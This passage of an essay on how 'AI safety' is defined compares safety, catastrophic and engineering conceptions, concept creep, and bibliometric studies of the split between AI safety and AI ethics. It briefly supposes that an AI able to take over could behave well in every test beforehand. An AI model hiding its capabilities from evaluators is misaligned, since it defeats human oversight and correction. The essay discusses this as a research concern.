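| Research on | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Engineering Conception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in a program that screens job applicants | In | Out | In if it uses hazard analysis |
| A self-driving car that misreads signs in fog | In | Out, unless the car stands in for a future system | In |
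| A companion chatbot that minors use | In | Out | Partly |
| A theorem about idealised agents | In if it aims to prevent harm | In if it aims to prevent a future catastrophe | Out |

The Safety Conception can accept all four, but it still excludes some research. If the hiring program has already rejected someone unfairly, research on how to stop this from happening again is AI safety, but research on what the employer owes that person is about justice, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini place it outside the field. They also exclude research on whether anyone has the right to hold the power that AI gives them, and on using AI to make life better.

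The car is the easiest case for safety engineers because they can name a hazard, such as missing a "slow down" sign in fog, and estimate how often it will lead to a crash. The chatbot is harder because, as Habli points out, this kind of analysis depends on a well-defined purpose and setting, which developers of general-purpose models often deliberately leave unspecified. A companion app has a clearer purpose than the general model it may run on, but a conversation with a lonely fourteen-year-old can still turn to almost any subject.

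Whether the theorem counts as AI safety depends on why someone proves it. It counts on two of the three conceptions if researchers at MIRI prove it in the hope of making advanced AI safer, but on none of them if a mathematician proves it out of curiosity, however useful it turns out to be.

The "Out" entries for the Catastrophic Conception are also open to question. If Kasirzadeh is right that many smaller harms could add up to a collapse, then unfair hiring and manipulative chatbots might contribute to a catastrophe. Whether to include them depends on how catastrophes happen, which is one of the things the field is supposed to find out.

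### Has "safety" stretched too far?

Fearnley and Habli, both at the University of York, describe how the term has widened but don't recommend a definition. They borrow the idea of "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that words for harm tend to expand in two directions, which he calls vertical and horizontal creep. In the 1970s, for instance, researchers used "bullying" for children's behaviour that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone weaker. The word later expanded vertically to cover milder behaviour, such as unintentional or one-off acts, and horizontally to cover different kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague or sending abuse online.

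Fearnley and Habli start from the meaning of "safety" in established engineering, which is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They find that AI safety has spread beyond this meaning, horizontally to cover systemic injustice and existential risk, and vertically from injury and severe trauma to everyday emotional wellbeing. On this account, a chatbot that encourages a child to self-harm would always have been a safety problem, while one that makes a teenager somewhat lonelier became a safety problem through the vertical spread.

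They see advantages in a broad concept of safety. AI can cause harms that older machines couldn't, and a broad concept makes people look for them. It could also improve safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. If "safe" might mean several things, the developer has to say which harms the argument covers.

But if "safety" covers everything, the word gives no guidance. Fearnley and Habli quote the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas, who said after the 2023 summit that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared the trend to asking the US workplace safety agency to prevent discrimination and layoffs as well.

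However, the direction of the concept's creep depends on the starting point. Fearnley and Habli start from engineering, so existential risk looks like a late addition. Lin and colleagues start from the discussions of AGI in the mid-2000s, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the Catastrophic Conception is as old as the phrase "AI safety". From that starting point, existential risk came first, and biased hiring and emotional wellbeing are the additions, so each group has reason to feel that the other has taken over its term.

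This gives people who worry about superintelligence a reason to want a separate name, such as "AGI safety". The better reason is that nobody could correct an AI system and try again after it had taken over, and a system capable of taking over might behave well in every test beforehand. An employer, by contrast, can check a hiring program for bias by comparing how it treats different groups, correct it and check again. Methods that work for bias may therefore be useless for preventing a takeover. In an organisation responsible for both, managers could point to real progress on bias while work on loss of control made none.

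Each side also accuses the other of using a definition that helps companies mislead the public. Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry that if safety means preventing a future catastrophe, a developer can talk about safety constantly while resisting rules on its present products. Fearnley and Habli cite the opposite worry, from Richard Ren and colleagues, that if safety includes every desirable property, a company can present an ordinary improvement in its model as progress on safety. Both tactics seem possible, and a definition alone won't prevent either.

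Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue against making existential risk from AI a separate discipline under any name. But a specialized problem can have its own name without being a separate field. Oncologists have their own journals and conferences and are still doctors. "AI safety" could cover all work to prevent harm from AI, and researchers could say "loss of control" or "hiring bias" when they mean one of those problems. "Loss of control" would be a better term than "AGI safety" because it describes the problem and doesn't depend on what counts as AGI. These names wouldn't settle the disagreement over who gets funding and whom politicians consult. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the field's borders matter in large part because they affect both.

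### The border with AI ethics

AI safety's most disputed border is with AI ethics, the research community that studies discrimination, surveillance and other harms from systems already in use. Several studies have tried to describe or measure the gap between the two.

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) argue that the people for whom existential risk is central form an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Its founding ideas include effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism, the view that the long-term future matters enormously. They examine how the community sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

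The researchers describe a typical route into the field, in which a computer science student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, chooses a career based on these ideas and ends up building language models at a technology company. Money helped the community grow, particularly in 2022, when the Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, gave out grants. The fund closed when his company, FTX, went bankrupt, but the community survived.

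Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly describes researchers who worry about existential risk as having built their own intellectual ecosystem. It suggests that in doing so they left behind academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths. Both accounts focus on the community itself, so neither shows how much of AI safety belongs to it.

For their 2025 review, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched the literature where that community is least visible. They selected 383 papers from 2,666 found in two databases and 117 found by following citations from 11 influential papers. They mapped which words appeared together in the abstracts and found four clusters. The largest was about people and society, including trust and accountability. The others were about training agents safely by trial and error, making classifiers reliable, and attacks on neural networks.

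Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a continuation of ordinary technological safety, like the work that made aircraft reliable. They also argue that equating AI safety with existential risk puts off researchers who care about safety for other reasons, gives the public a false idea of the field, and may turn people who doubt the existential risk against safety measures in general. Their review doesn't test any of these effects.

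In their larger 2026 comparison, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics and safety papers differ in timing as well as topic. Ethics papers mostly deal with injustice and harm that has already happened, while safety papers deal with what more capable systems might do. They describe four ways of handling the divide: attacking the other side, ignoring it, politely sharing conferences without engaging, and working together on shared problems. They recommend the last, and suggest starting with transparency and weak governance.

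Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used coauthorship to measure whether AI safety and AI ethics researchers already work together. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model then classified as relevant. This left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both. They labeled each author in the same way and drew a network of coauthorships.

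By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations stay within one side. If authors were paired at random, leaving out those with keywords from both sides, only about half of the pairs would match. Links between the sides are also longer than chance would predict. Only 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author are within five steps of each other through shared co-authors, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the labels.

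Roytburg and Miller also say that the connection between the fields is fragile because it depends on very few people. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest routes between the two sides. But with shuffled labels the figure was still 86.4%, so this is mostly a feature of the network as a whole, in which a few prolific people connect everyone. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection, 51% had keywords from both sides, which is evidence against a complete split. They also don't report how separate other neighbouring fields are, such as computer vision and language processing, so we can't easily tell whether 83.1% is unusual.

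*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences, with a definition of safety that follows AI companies' own risk frameworks. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). In 2025 they overtook ethics papers, which numbered 1,213.

Their results are the best available evidence on the operative concept, at least at conferences, and they don't fit the Catastrophic Conception well. Only 28 of 2,182 safety papers (1.3%) were mainly about controlling untrusted models, scheming, tests for dangerous abilities or biological risk. The largest topics were interpretability, attacks on models to find their weaknesses, and alignment training. Some of that work is surely motivated by concern about catastrophe, and the study left out preprints and blog posts, where much research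 on scheming appears.

They don't fit the Safety Conception well either. Only 11.3% of the safety abstracts mentioned any harm that AI does to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of the ethics abstracts. Part of this gap comes from the coding rules, which didn't count mentions of "harmful content" or catastrophic risk. Silva and Oduro's main concern is racism against Black people. Eight of the safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their definitions usually classify work on social bias as ethics, which would by itself produce some of this result.

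To get around that problem, they took all 254 papers in either field that focused on race and recorded which vocabulary each abstract used for the harm, regardless of the paper's label. Only three described the harm in the language of safety. The others included studies that found that toxic-language filters and alignment training harmed some users, especially speakers of African American English. Developers introduce such filters to make their systems safer, but the researchers who found that the filters did harm published their results as ethics.
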